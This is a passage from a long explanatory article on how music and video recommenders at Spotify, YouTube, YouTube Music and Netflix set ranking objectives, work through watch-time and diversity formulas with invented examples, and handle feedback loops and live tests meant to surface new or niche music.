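Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of playing a current favourite if Spotify recommends it, and 55 per cent if it doesn't. For a song they loved ten years ago and have since forgotten, the chances are 30 and 2 per cent. Ranking by predicted plays puts the current favourite first, but ranking by how much a recommendation raises the chance of a play puts the forgotten song first, because its chance rises by 28 percentage points rather than 5. The full formula multiplies this increase by the effect that a play today would have on future listening.

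Maystre and colleagues applied this reasoning to past listening to three podcasts, but had not yet tested it in the live app. Recommendations often appeared to have the most impact on people who had listened to a podcast relatively little. If the same holds for music, a playlist of current favourites could get many plays while adding very little to what people would have played anyway.

### Rewarding variety directly

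Hansen and colleagues at Spotify took a more direct approach by adding diversity to the objective function. They used two months of listening data from 1 million people, taken from sessions where the listener picked a playlist and software ordered the songs. They measured diversity by how unpopular a track was and how much it differed from what the listener had played before.

They first compared four ranking methods that ignored diversity. The simplest ranked tracks by similarity to past listening, and the other three were neural networks of increasing complexity. The networks predicted what people would play 2 to 3 per cent more accurately than the simplest method, but the tracks they picked were over 4 per cent more popular. According to Hansen, more complex methods tend to give less diverse recommendations. This pattern holds only partly when diversity is judged by similarity to past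 listening. All three networks picked tracks less similar to past listening than the simplest method did, but among the networks, similarity rose with complexity.

The team then trained the most complex network with a reward for variety:

reward = played − 0.1 + α × diversity × played

"Played" is 1 if the listener plays the track and 0 if they skip it, and α sets how much diversity counts. Because diversity is multiplied by "played", the system gains nothing from an unusual track that the listener skips.

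Suppose a typical track has a diversity of 0 and an 80 per cent chance of being played. Its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.70. An unusual track has a diversity of 1 and a 65 per cent chance of being played. With α at 0.3, its expected reward is 0.65 × 1.3 − 0.1, or about 0.75, so the system ranks it higher. If the unusual track's chance were below about 62 per cent, the typical track would rank higher.

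The table shows how adding the reward for variety changed the network's recommendations. The team trained the network separately for each kind of diversity.

| α | Change in popularity | Cost in successful picks | Change in similarity to past listening | Cost in successful picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.3% | −0.2% | −2.2% | −0.04% |
| 0.3 | −12.6% | −0.8% | −7.1% | −0.4% |
| 0.5 | −16.1% | −1.5% | −10.8% | −1.1% |

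Adding variety seems to reduce performance very little here. Moving away from hits caused only a small loss, as one would expect if popularity is not correlated with skipping. A simpler method, which added a diversity bonus to each track's score, did nearly as well.

These results come from a simulation based on past sessions, not from listeners hearing the new recommendations. The simulation assumed that people would play or skip each track just as they originally had, whatever came before it. But a listener might accept one strange song between two favourites and give up after three in a row. The researchers also say that small gains on such measures have led to much larger gains in live tests, so small losses might also be larger in live tests.

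The range of music was limited too, because the software could only reorder songs from the playlist the listener had picked. Someone who chose a jazz playlist might hear more obscure jazz, but wouldn't hear the Recife song unless somebody had added it to that playlist.

### Letting listeners ask

Recommenders have to predict whether a listener wants a favourite song or something unexpected, and Spotify has increasingly let listeners say which they want. In 2025 it began letting them make requests to DJ, a feature that plays a personalised stream of songs with commentary from a synthetic voice. In 2026, Spotify announced that subscribers could make these requests from the home screen. Listeners can also write a description of the playlist they want and have software create it.

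Other controls let listeners correct what the recommender learns. They can exclude playlists from their taste profile, so that children's songs or white noise have less influence on Discover Weekly. In *Experience a New Dimension of Music Discovery With More Controls*, Spotify announced further tools for refining recommendations and changes to the queue of upcoming songs.

The controls can make listening broader or narrower. A parent who excludes nursery rhymes may get recommendations that are less varied by any of the usual measures, and be much happier with them. A request for "accordion music from north-eastern Brazil that I haven't heard" could bring up the Recife song for someone whose past listening gave no sign that they would like it. A request for "more songs like my favourites" would produce a comfort-zone playlist.

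Written prompts also blur the distinction between organic and programmed listening. Anderson and colleagues counted a play that followed a search as organic because the listener had typed the query, even though an algorithm ranked the results. They counted a radio station based on a song as programmed, even though the listener had picked the song. A playlist made from a written prompt fits both categories, since the listener writes the request and an algorithm chooses the songs. If researchers counted such playlists as organic, programmed listening could appear to decline while algorithms were choosing more of the music.

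More control won't necessarily lead people to explore more. Shakespeare and Roth combined survey answers from Deezer users with records of their listening. They found that users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but chose less new music than the algorithm had offered them.

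## YouTube: watch time, sessions and long listening

The tracks Spotify recommends usually last a few minutes. On YouTube, a four-minute music video competes for screen space with hour-long mixes, full albums and round-the-clock music streams. Which of these YouTube shows depends on how it measures success, and the company has changed that measure several times.

### Four measures of the same listening

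Suppose YouTube shows a singer's new music video to 1,000 people, and an hour-long accordion mix that includes the Recife song to another 1,000. Fifty people click on the music video and watch for an average of 200 seconds. Only ten click on the mix, but they stay for an average of 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Clicks show only that a title and thumbnail appealed to people. Watch time is how long they watched the video. Session length also includes the time they spent on other videos during the same visit. Surveyed satisfaction is the rating they give the video if YouTube asks for one afterwards.

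Suppose people watch other videos for 400 seconds after the music video and for 100 seconds after the mix. If YouTube asked, they would give four or five stars to 95 per cent of their time on the music video but to only half of their time on the mix, because many played the mix in the background.

| Measure, per 1,000 people | Music video | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Watch time of the video itself | 10,000 seconds | 18,000 seconds |
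| Watch time of the video and the rest of the session | 30,000 seconds | 19,000 seconds |
| Watch time that viewers rate highly | 9,500 seconds | 9,000 seconds |

The mix comes out ahead only on its own watch time.

### From clicks to satisfaction

According to YouTube's 2021 account, in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, and most people found videos through searches or links from other sites. Engineers later trained the recommender to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, views surged, but people often moved from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

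On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended. Views fell, but just as many people visited the site, and they watched for longer. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though some of that rise may have had other causes. In October, YouTube began adjusting its search results to favour watch time too. The change also suited YouTube financially, since people who watch for longer see more adverts.

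Watch time also became a company-wide goal. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in 2013 YouTube set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. In February 2026, a lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction questioned Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, about this goal. Goodrow replied, "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," according to the newspaper Dawn.

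Goodrow was defending his employer, though, and Fortune reported that YouTube used company-wide metrics to guide both staff pay and the recommender. His answer fits YouTube's later system better than the watch-time ranking of 2016.

By 2019 the ranking combined several targets, which Zhao and colleagues divided into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes. The "valued watchtime" that YouTube described in 2021 left out time spent on videos that viewers rated poorly. But in January 2022 YouTube still told users that longer watch time suggested they had found a video more valuable.

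On its current help page, YouTube describes its recommender's goals more broadly, as helping people find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré said in September 2026 that the company judges this by whether people return and feel that YouTube was worth their time. He added that time spent may count for more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. If so, the accordion mix could rank above the music video on one device and below it on the other. Beaupré gave no figures for the weights, and his interviewer also worked for YouTube.

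### Was session length ever a target?

In August 2012, YouTube told creators that its suggested videos now favoured those that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". It wrote that it was optimising for "how a video contributes to a longer viewing session on YouTube". This is clear evidence from the company itself that session length was a target for suggested videos at the time, but the blog post does not show how engineers calculated each video's contribution. The calculation is difficult because someone who plays a song and then stays for an hour might have stayed anyway.

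The 2016 paper by Covington and Adams offers much less support. It cites the 2012 post only as evidence that watch time captures engagement better than clicks do. Their model predicts how long someone will watch one video and does not count time spent on later videos. But they write that the final objective was "generally" a simple function of this prediction, so it could have included other terms.

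The formula Wu and colleagues published in 2024 again covers more than the next video, since it includes the viewer's predicted satisfaction from future use of YouTube. But a longer session raises the score only if the viewer is likely to be satisfied with it. YouTube's current help page does not list session length as a signal, though it advises creators to use series, playlists and end screens to keep people watching.

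The idea that session length affects ranking spread among creators. Derral Eves, who coaches creators on building a YouTube audience, promoted session watch time as the most important ranking factor. On TubeTalk, a podcast for video creators, one speaker recalled that YouTube's training had stressed keeping people on the site rather than making longer videos. Creators therefore had good reason to believe this in 2012, but YouTube's later papers and statements do not support it as a general rule.

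### How YouTube turned clicks and seconds into one score

Covington and Adams needed a single number reflecting both how likely people are to click on a video and how long they then watch. They got it by changing logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether someone clicks. The prediction can be written as odds, the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. The music video has 50 clicks and 950 non-clicks, so its ordinary odds are 50/950, or about 0.05.

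The change was to weight each click by the number of seconds that the person watched, while every non-click kept a weight of 1. A viewing of 200 seconds therefore counts as much as 200 separate clicks. Suppose a video has N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Training looks for the click probability p that best fits the weighted data, which means making this quantity as large as possible:

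(T₁ + … + Tₖ) ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p)

The maximum is where the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. On the right, the numerator is the total watch time and the denominator is the number of people who did not click. If E is the average watch time per impression and P is the share of impressions that lead to a click, dividing both by N gives

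odds = E / (1 − P) ≈ E

The approximation works because P is small. When only a few people in a hundred click, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time.

| | Music video | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Average viewing | 200 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Watch time per impression (E) | 10 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Learned odds | 10,000/950 = 10.5 | 18,000/990 = 18.2 |

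The mix ranks higher, although five times as many people click on the music video. The music video would need 90 clicks to match the mix's watch time. The mix would lose its lead if its listeners left before 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

This derivation treats all impressions of a video as identical. In the real system, a neural network with hundreds of inputs estimates the odds separately for each viewer and video. The network outputs the logarithm of the odds, and the software applies the exponential function to recover the odds before ranking.

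When Covington and Adams weighted clicks and non-clicks equally instead, their measure of error rose by 4.1 per cent. That measure was based on watch time, so the result shows that weighting clicks by watch time helps to predict watch time, not that viewers preferred the videos ranked highest. YouTube still uses the same quantity, watch time per impression, to pick the winner when creators test different titles for a video, according to PPC Land.

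### What the formula predicts for music

A ranking based on watch time should favour music that people leave on. If every song in the hour-long mix lasts 200 seconds, the mix has 18 songs, and a listener who stays for half an hour hears nine. The ten people who click on it therefore account for 90 song plays, compared with 50 plays of the music video. The Recife song benefits if it comes early in the mix, but most listeners will leave before the fifteenth song.

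Someone who plays the mix hears nine songs instead of one, but all nine are accordion music. Everyone who starts at the beginning hears the same songs in the same order, so the person who compiled the mix has much the same influence as a playlist editor. Concentration figures may not reflect any of this, because YouTube counts each play as one view of the mix and no views of the Recife song.

A full album has a similar advantage because it can carry a listener into songs they would never have clicked on, though usually by a single artist. A live stream has no end, so its watch time has no natural limit. One person who leaves a stream on for eight hours while they sleep adds 28,800 seconds of watch time, as much as 144 average viewings of the music video.

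In autoplay, where YouTube starts the next video by itself, the mix's low click rate no longer matters. If listeners stayed as long as in the example, the mix would get nine times the music video's watch time per play, compared with 1.8 times per impression on a page of thumbnails. The real gap would probably be smaller, because people who get a mix automatically, unlike those who choose one, may not want it.

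With autoplay, it also matters whether the target is one video or the session. A song that leads on to ten more songs would do well under the 2012 session target, but the 2016 formula counts only the few minutes spent on the song itself. The 2016 formula therefore favours putting all eleven songs into one upload.

Several features of the system work against long videos. In its 2012 post, YouTube warned creators that longer videos do not automatically get more watch time, because people may lose interest. It has also told them that it uses both the average percentage of a video that people watch and the average number of minutes. The mix has the lower percentage, because its listeners hear half of it, while 200 seconds is 83 per cent of a four-minute music video.

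Long videos may also be at a disadvantage before the ranking starts. Covington and Adams trained the model that picks the candidates by counting completed videos as positive examples, and few people finish an hour-long mix. They also used the same number of examples from each user to keep a small group of very active people from dominating, so someone who plays music on YouTube all day has no more influence on this first stage than an occasional visitor.

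Other choices at this stage also affect which songs can be recommended. The model learned from several weeks of viewing, so it would tend to underestimate demand for a song that had just become popular. Covington and Adams corrected this by including the age of each example in the training data, and illustrated the result with Zayn's song "Pillowtalk". In live tests, the change greatly increased the watch time of recent uploads. They also noticed that people often start exploring a genre with its most popular artists and then move on to smaller niches. Training the model to predict the next video a person watched worked much better than training it to predict a video removed at random from their history.

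### Clicks still matter

Wilson, in *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, analysed data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018 and found that the share of people who clicked on a new video was by far the best predictor of how many views it got from recommendations. This finding seems to contradict the emphasis on watch time.

This could happen even if YouTube ranked purely by watch time, because watch time per impression is the click rate multiplied by the average viewing time. If click rates range from 1 to 10 per cent and viewing times only from two to four minutes, clicks account for most of the difference between videos. Some of the relationship is also arithmetic, since the number of views from recommendations equals impressions multiplied by the click rate. Hour-long mixes are unusual because people may watch them long enough to make up for very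 few clicks.

### Where YouTube's suggestions lead

Long mixes might keep people within one style, but so might short videos that YouTube suggests one after another. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020) mapped these suggestions in *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations* to see how easily a viewer could leave the area where they started.

The team began with 684 videos, including popular ones from Reddit and from YouTube's most-subscribed channels. Software opened each video anonymously from the Paris region and recorded the suggestions that kept appearing beside it, usually 20 to 30. It repeated this for the suggested videos and their suggestions, producing a map of about 3,200 videos around each starting point. The team then simulated a viewer who clicked on suggestions at random for twenty steps.

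Music videos led overwhelmingly to other music videos, and Roth and colleagues call the category "massively self-reinforcing". Videos with many views also tended to lead to others with many views. The map around a popular video typically contained fewer videos but more links between them (the correlation between views and map size was −0.44). On these smaller maps, the simulated viewer saw more distinct videos but a narrower range of topics.

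The suggestions changed over time but did not lead much further from the starting video. After nearly two weeks, an average of 58 per cent of the suggestions beside a starting video were new, but almost four in five of these had already appeared elsewhere on the original map, two or three clicks away. Individual songs can still spread beyond the videos they are usually grouped with, as the 1980s Japanese pop song "Plastic Love" did.

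Roth and colleagues suggest that popular videos have more tightly connected maps because YouTube has more data on what else their viewers watch. They consider YouTube an exception, because most of the research they cite on other platforms found that recommendations did not reduce diversity. To check that the maps reflected what people notice, they asked six volunteers to judge how similar the suggestions beside various videos were. The volunteers found the suggestions most alike where the maps were most tightly connected.

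The result is limited evidence about musical diversity. "Music" is a single category on YouTube, so a path from fado to techno to Gregorian chant would count as staying in the same category. People who start a music video probably want more music. About half of the starting videos came from political sources, and the simulated viewer had no history or taste. According to Beaupré, most of the suggestions beside a video are now based on the viewer's habits, which an anonymous visit cannot reproduce.

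The study also did not test whether watch time causes the pattern. Roth and colleagues write that the most confined maps surround the videos with the largest audiences and "plausibly" the most viewing time, but they counted views, and a video can have many views even if most people soon leave. A ranking based on clicks might produce the same maps, because the same listeners' clicks would also show that people who play one song tend to play similar ones.

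The prediction about long mixes is therefore mathematically sound, but neither this study nor YouTube's announcements test it. In its 2012 announcements, YouTube reported that people watched more, but did not separate music from other videos or long videos from short ones. Comparing the share of music listening that went to mixes and albums before and after 15 March 2012 would provide some evidence. An experiment that gave random groups of users different weights on watch time would provide much better evidence, if the researchers also identified the songs inside each mix. Otherwise, a move from twenty separate songs to one mix of the same twenty would look like a sharp fall in variety.

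### Shorts and YouTube Music

YouTube's ranking target varies across the service. YouTube has said, in remarks reported by Social Media Today, that the home page and the list of what to watch next each have their own ranking models. The Shorts feed of brief vertical videos and the separate YouTube Music app differ even more.

The 2016 method would not work unchanged in a feed like Shorts, where people swipe between videos and each starts playing without a click. If every impression counts as a click, N − k is zero and the odds are infinite for every video. Engineers would have to define "yes" differently, for example as staying beyond the first few seconds, or predict the watch time directly. A short video can also accumulate far less watch time from a patient listener. One person could listen to the accordion mix for half an hour on the main site, but would have to play a 30-second clip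 of the Recife song 60 times to reach the same total.

Beaupré says that people watching on television want longer videos because they dislike picking up the remote every few minutes, and that YouTube's recommendations follow this demand. He also says that short videos succeed because people are tired of making choices. But PPC Land points out that YouTube changed its home page in 2025 to give more space to rows of Shorts and less to long videos. Nobody outside the company can separate what viewers wanted from what the new layout encouraged. Under either explanation, the ordinary four-minute music video is awkwardly placed because it is too long for people swiping through short videos and too short for people watching on television.

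Ranganathan and colleagues report that YouTube Music's home page ranks songs, albums, playlists, artists and automatically generated mixes against one another. Google's engineers have tested ways to make new music more visible there. The ranking model predicts clicks, watch time and several other kinds of engagement, and trains continuously on the past four weeks of data. It also learns to imitate the predictions of a larger model that Google trained on YouTube data, so viewing on the main site can influence what the music app recommends.

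A song and a playlist can compete for the same place on this home page, which raises a problem similar to that of the music video and the mix. The playlist may keep someone listening for hours, and it is more likely to outrank the song if engineers credit it with all of that listening rather than only the first track.

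## Feedback loops and live tests of breaking them

YouTube Music keeps retraining its ranking model on how people respond to what the app shows them, so the model learns partly from the results of its own earlier rankings. This feedback loop tends to keep familiar songs at the top of the page.

### How a favourite stays on top

Suppose a home page has room for one song, and the model must choose between a listener's favourite fado song and the accordion song from Recife. The model correctly estimates from many past plays that the listener will play the fado song on 30 per cent of visits (the numbers here are invented). It has almost no data on the Recife song and cautiously estimates 20 per cent, though this listener would play it on 40 per cent of visits.

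The page therefore shows the fado song, and the listener plays it 30 times over the next 100 visits. Those plays enter the training data, so the next model has even more evidence that the fado song does well. The Recife song was not shown, so it got no plays and its estimate stays at 20 per cent. The same thing happens in every later round. Engineers who compare the predictions with the logs will find the predictions accurate, because the logs cover only the song that the page showed.

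Much of a recommender's training data can come from plays of tracks it recommended. *Yambda-5B* (2025) describes a dataset from the Russian streaming service Yandex Music in which 49 per cent of 4.65 billion plays came from recommendations.

Familiar songs would do well even without a loop, though. In *Beyond the past*, Tran, Sguerra and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4 million Deezer users and included only plays people had picked themselves. In the sessions their model had to predict, 84 per cent of tracks were repeats, so a model that predicts people will replay their favourites is usually right. The data covered only the 50,000 most popular tracks, and the share of repeats may differ for obscure music. The loop makes the preference for familiar songs look stronger than it is, because listeners get few chances to show what else they would enjoy.

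### Why new releases and old discoveries need different help

On the day the Recife song comes out, nobody has played it, so the model has no data showing that anyone likes it. An accordion record from 1974 may have thousands of plays, and the model may predict quite well who enjoys it. But this listener has never played it, and it has to compete with songs they play every week.

More data about a song would help a new release but might do little for an old record. Ranganathan and colleagues therefore treat debiasing, which corrects errors in what a model learns from its logs, as a separate goal from showing people new music. Even an unbiased model could rank a new song low because it has too little data about it.

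New releases are often by artists the recommender already has data on. In *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026), artists with no earlier tracks accounted for 15 per cent of interactions with new tracks in one dataset and 6.5 per cent in another. A recommender can use an established artist's older songs to predict who will like the new one. The feedback loop may partly explain these low shares, since unknown artists get few plays if recommenders rarely show them.

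### Six changes to YouTube Music's home page

Ranganathan and colleagues tested six ways of weakening the feedback loop. Each test ran for two weeks, with millions of daily visitors in each group, and the team compared all six with the same unchanged home page. They changed only the ranking, so the changes could not help songs that the earlier retrieval step had missed.

- A boost for new releases multiplied the score of anything released in the past week.
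- A rule for mixing release dates demoted some items so that the page contained music of different ages.
- Extra weight on recent days made yesterday's clicks count for more in training than clicks from four weeks ago.
- A correction for screen position estimated how much a prominent place raises clicks, and left that effect out of the final ranking.
- A boost for uncertain items raised the scores of music whose appeal the model found hardest to predict.
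- Extra training on uncertain items used the same estimates of uncertainty to decide how much each training example counted, without changing the scores directly.

The team also tried inverse propensity scoring, which weights each training example by 1/p, where p is the estimated chance that it would enter the data. An example with a 1 per cent chance counts a hundred times as much as one that was certain to appear, so a few examples can dominate the training. The versions the team tried were unstable, so none reached users.

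The table shows percentage changes from the control group. A dash means that the difference could easily be chance.

| Change | New releases, 1 day | New releases, 7 days | Novel music | Artist diversity | Home page engagement | Home page repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost for new releases | – | – | – | – | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Mixing release dates | – | – | – | −1.17 | – | +0.22 |
| Extra weight on recent days | – | – | +0.91 | −0.27 | – | – |
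| Correction for screen position | – | −3.39 | +4.70 | +0.79 | – | −0.53 |
| Boost for uncertain items | +7.75 | +3.30 | – | −0.95 | – | −0.94 |
| Extra training on uncertain items | +4.33 | – | −1.46 | +0.17 | −0.40 | −0.23 |

The first three columns measure engagement, such as clicks and plays, with each kind of music. With 36 comparisons at the usual 95 per cent level, about two would look significant by chance. The smallest effects, such as the 0.17 per cent rise in artist diversity, are therefore doubtful, but the 4.70 per cent rise in novel music is very unlikely to be due to chance.

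YouTube Music already had a rule for spreading out songs by the same artist. Adding a rule to mix release dates weakened the effect of the artist rule, so the page became less varied by artist.

### Why the boost for new releases disappeared

The boost gave new releases many more impressions in the first days of the test, but many of those impressions got no clicks. In response, other parts of the system showed the songs less, and within a few days impressions were back to about the normal level.

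Ranganathan and colleagues give two reasons. The home page demotes items it has shown too often, and the retrained model learned that the boosted songs got few clicks per impression. The test did not separate the two effects, but the team says the demotions act faster than the model can adapt.

A temporary boost can have lasting effects if people like what it shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

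Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos because it had shown them too few, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. By this account, a boost for the Recife song could have a lasting effect if it reached people who enjoy accordion music. Boosting every new release shows many people songs they don't want, and the system also learns from their responses.

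New releases may also do better in a section of their own, where they don't compete with old favourites. Briand and colleagues at Deezer tested this kind of row in 2023 (*Let's Get It Started*, 2024). Replacing editors' choices with personal recommendations tripled the number of new albums displayed each week and increased the number clicked by 50%. A version that explored by sampling different albums each time someone refreshed the app did no better.

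### Correcting for position on the screen

If the app usually puts favourites near the top of the page, the model may credit them with clicks that they owe to their position. To separate a song's appeal from the effect of its position, Ranganathan and colleagues added a small network that saw only an item's position and the type of device. During training, the model added the two parts together:

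log-odds of a click = appeal of the item to this listener + effect of position and device

When ranking songs for users, the software left out the part of the click prediction that came from a song's position. That part was added to the log-odds of a click, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top position doubles the odds. The fado song has odds of 0.30 there, and the Recife song has odds of 0.20 further down. Without the top position, the fado song's odds would be 0.15, so the Recife song should rank higher.

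The correction raised engagement with novel music by 4.70 per cent and artist diversity by 0.79 per cent. The least-shown fifth of items got 9.2 per cent more impressions, the largest increase from any single change, although from a low base.

Engagement with music released in the past seven days fell by 3.39 per cent. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that new songs by popular artists had benefited from the bias that the correction removed. Songs by unknown artists did not make up the loss, because the model still had too little evidence about them.

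The correction can also go too far. If a song is at the top because an earlier model rightly predicted that the listener would love it, part of the apparent position effect is the song's appeal. Home page engagement did not change measurably, which suggests that any such error was small. But the correction changed the whole range of predicted scores, so engineers would have to retune the other parts of the system that use them.

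### Boosting what the model is unsure about

The boost for uncertain items depends on how much evidence the model has. In simplified form:

score = predicted appeal × (1 + c × uncertainty)

where c sets the strength of the boost. If the fado song has a predicted appeal of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and the Recife song has 0.15 and 0.6, then with c at 1 the fado song scores 0.22 and the Recife song 0.24. As people play or ignore the Recife song, its uncertainty falls and the boost shrinks.

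This boost produced the largest gains for new releases, 7.75 per cent on the one-day measure and 3.30 per cent on the seven-day measure, with no measurable loss of home page engagement. But artist diversity fell by 0.95 per cent, and engagement with novel music did not change. The model's predictions were most uncertain for songs with no listening history from any user, so the boost favoured new releases over old records that a particular listener had never heard.

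It is unclear how much of the gain came from the boost. In another group, the team added the uncertainty estimate to the model but did not use it in the ranking, and one-day new-release engagement still rose by 5.32 per cent. Ranganathan and colleagues cannot fully explain this, but learning an extra task may have changed what the rest of the model learned. The boost added only about 2.4 percentage points over the version without it, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap.

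Extra training on uncertain items helped mainly on the day of release, but it reduced engagement with novel music and with the home page as a whole.

In a test that lasted only one week, the team then combined this extra training with the correction for screen position. Artist diversity rose by 0.90 per cent, but the one-day gain for new releases was no longer distinguishable from chance, and home page engagement fell by 0.43 per cent. The paper gives the rise in novel-music engagement as 2.92 per cent in its results table and 1.85 per cent in its text, both smaller than the gain from the position correction alone.

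### What a two-week test can miss

The tests measured what people clicked and played on one page of one app. They lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether listeners kept the songs they discovered or stayed with the service longer.

Comparing the groups can also understate the effect of the change. Large ranking models need more data than a small test group can supply, so companies often train both versions on data from everyone. If people in the test group discover the Recife song, their plays can lead the control group's model to recommend it too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

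*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in a test that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among countries without the promotion, those whose viewing overlapped more with that of countries with the promotion engaged more with recent content. The researchers note that this correlation does not prove that shared data was the cause.

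Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided part of the problem by dividing the content as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users might see only 5 per cent of the catalogue, while a control group of another 5 per cent of users would see only a different 5 per cent of the catalogue. The test, on a large short-video platform, reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video no longer qualified for these places once it had enough positive responses, and the team counted only what happened afterwards.

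Compared with the control group, 119.4 per cent more videos then received over 100 positive responses in seven days. Over three months, about 50 per cent more videos passed each of several much higher thresholds, including 10 million responses. Some of the videos that got early help therefore later became very popular without it.

In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. A music service might also benefit from helping more songs find an audience, even if an ordinary two-week test shows no gain. But people replay songs far more often than short videos, so listeners may need less new music to stay satisfied.

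### The same recommender on music and shopping data

Researchers can simulate a feedback loop over years, though the results depend on how they assume people choose. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of listening and shopping with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. It used listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists, and purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers, covering 1,448 products. At each choice, a simulated user either took one of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of recommended choices from zero to 100 per cent.

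The same recommender could have very different effects on the two datasets. SpectralCF looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when users ignored its recommendations and 0.95 when they followed them completely. On Last.fm, SpectralCF changed concentration only slightly. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, brought new listeners to niche artists on Last.fm.

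On Amazon, the most popular items attracted new buyers, and customers became more alike. The overlap between users more than doubled with some recommenders. On Last.fm, the most popular items gained almost no new listeners, but their existing listeners played them more. The overlap between users there rose by at most about 15 per cent.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the data, since Last.fm users had many more items to choose from and less in common. How the models fitted the data may also matter. Before the simulated loop began, SpectralCF recommended 1.7 per cent of the Amazon products, compared with 57 per cent of the Last.fm artists, and a recommender that starts with so few products will concentrate sales whatever the type of product.

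Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual diversity fell over time with every recommender, although it ended higher when Last.fm users followed more recommendations. Some of the decline must come from the simulated users' own habits, because it occurred at every adoption rate, including zero. This makes it weaker evidence against recommenders.

The measure is also a problem because it shows how evenly people divided their plays among the artists they heard, not how many artists they heard. Someone who plays two artists ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If they also try twenty more artists once each, it rises to 0.41, which counts as a loss of diversity in the study.

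Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, found a similar dependence on the model within music alone. They simulated 100 rounds of recommendations using newer Last.fm data and measured how much of the music came from each listener's own country. With NeuMF, a neural network, that share fell from about 18 per cent in people's original listening to 11 per cent in recommendations, a relative drop of 39.7 per cent. With ItemKNN the share hardly changed on average, but the mix of countries in individual users' listening shifted more than with any other personalised method. The simulation did not let users replay songs, so it left out the repeat listening that makes the loop so strong in music.

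### Netflix's middle titles

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment at Netflix that tested how improving a recommender affects how concentrated viewing is. The experiment compared two groups among 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the test. All the researchers were Netflix employees.

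They called the most-played 5 per cent of titles superstars, the next 45 per cent the middle and the remaining half the long tail. The improvements moved recommendations and plays from superstars to the middle, and the long tail hardly changed. To measure concentration, the team squared each title's share of the total and added the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index is 0.5 if two titles have half the plays each, and 0.1 if ten have a tenth each. The index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations but only 1.2 per cent for plays, partly because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started. Viewing time rose by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles per person by 1.2 per cent, so the shift away from hits did not reduce engagement.

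Aridor and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much data the recommender has on each title. When it has little data on who would like a film, it tends to suggest a hit instead. As it improves, it needs less data to find the right viewers. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough data and enough potential fans. Hits already reach their audience, and titles in the long tail still have too little data.

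The researchers expect the same in other markets that meet these conditions, and mention music as a candidate. But the boundaries would be very different, since the top 5 per cent of a 100-million-song catalogue would be 5 million songs, including many by artists with only a modest following. The musical equivalent of Netflix's middle is therefore probably an artist with an established audience, not an unknown band from Recife on its first release.

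Replays could also change the result for music, because a music recommender can improve by predicting more accurately which favourite someone wants to hear again, while a film recommender improves mainly by finding something else to watch. Hansen's more accurate networks at Spotify also picked more popular tracks. Netflix's result shows that better recommendations can spread attention more widely. To find out whether its own improvements do the same, a music service would need to run the same kind of test and count replays separately.

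## How musicians, labels and generated tracks adapt

In Netflix's test, both groups chose from the same films and series. Over time, a recommender can also change what music is available, as musicians and labels adapt to it. TikTok, Spotify and YouTube encourage different changes.

On TikTok, the most valuable part of the accordion song from Recife would be a 15-second passage that people can dance to or use as background music for a recipe video. On Spotify, the song needs to keep people listening for 30 seconds, the point at which a play starts to earn royalties, and to suit a playlist for cooking or studying. On YouTube, the band might do better to put the song in an hour-long mix, which can get far more watch time than a single music video.

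### Shorter songs and earlier hooks

Streaming services such as Spotify put royalties into a pool and divide it roughly by plays:

payment to a song = pool × plays of the song / plays of all songs

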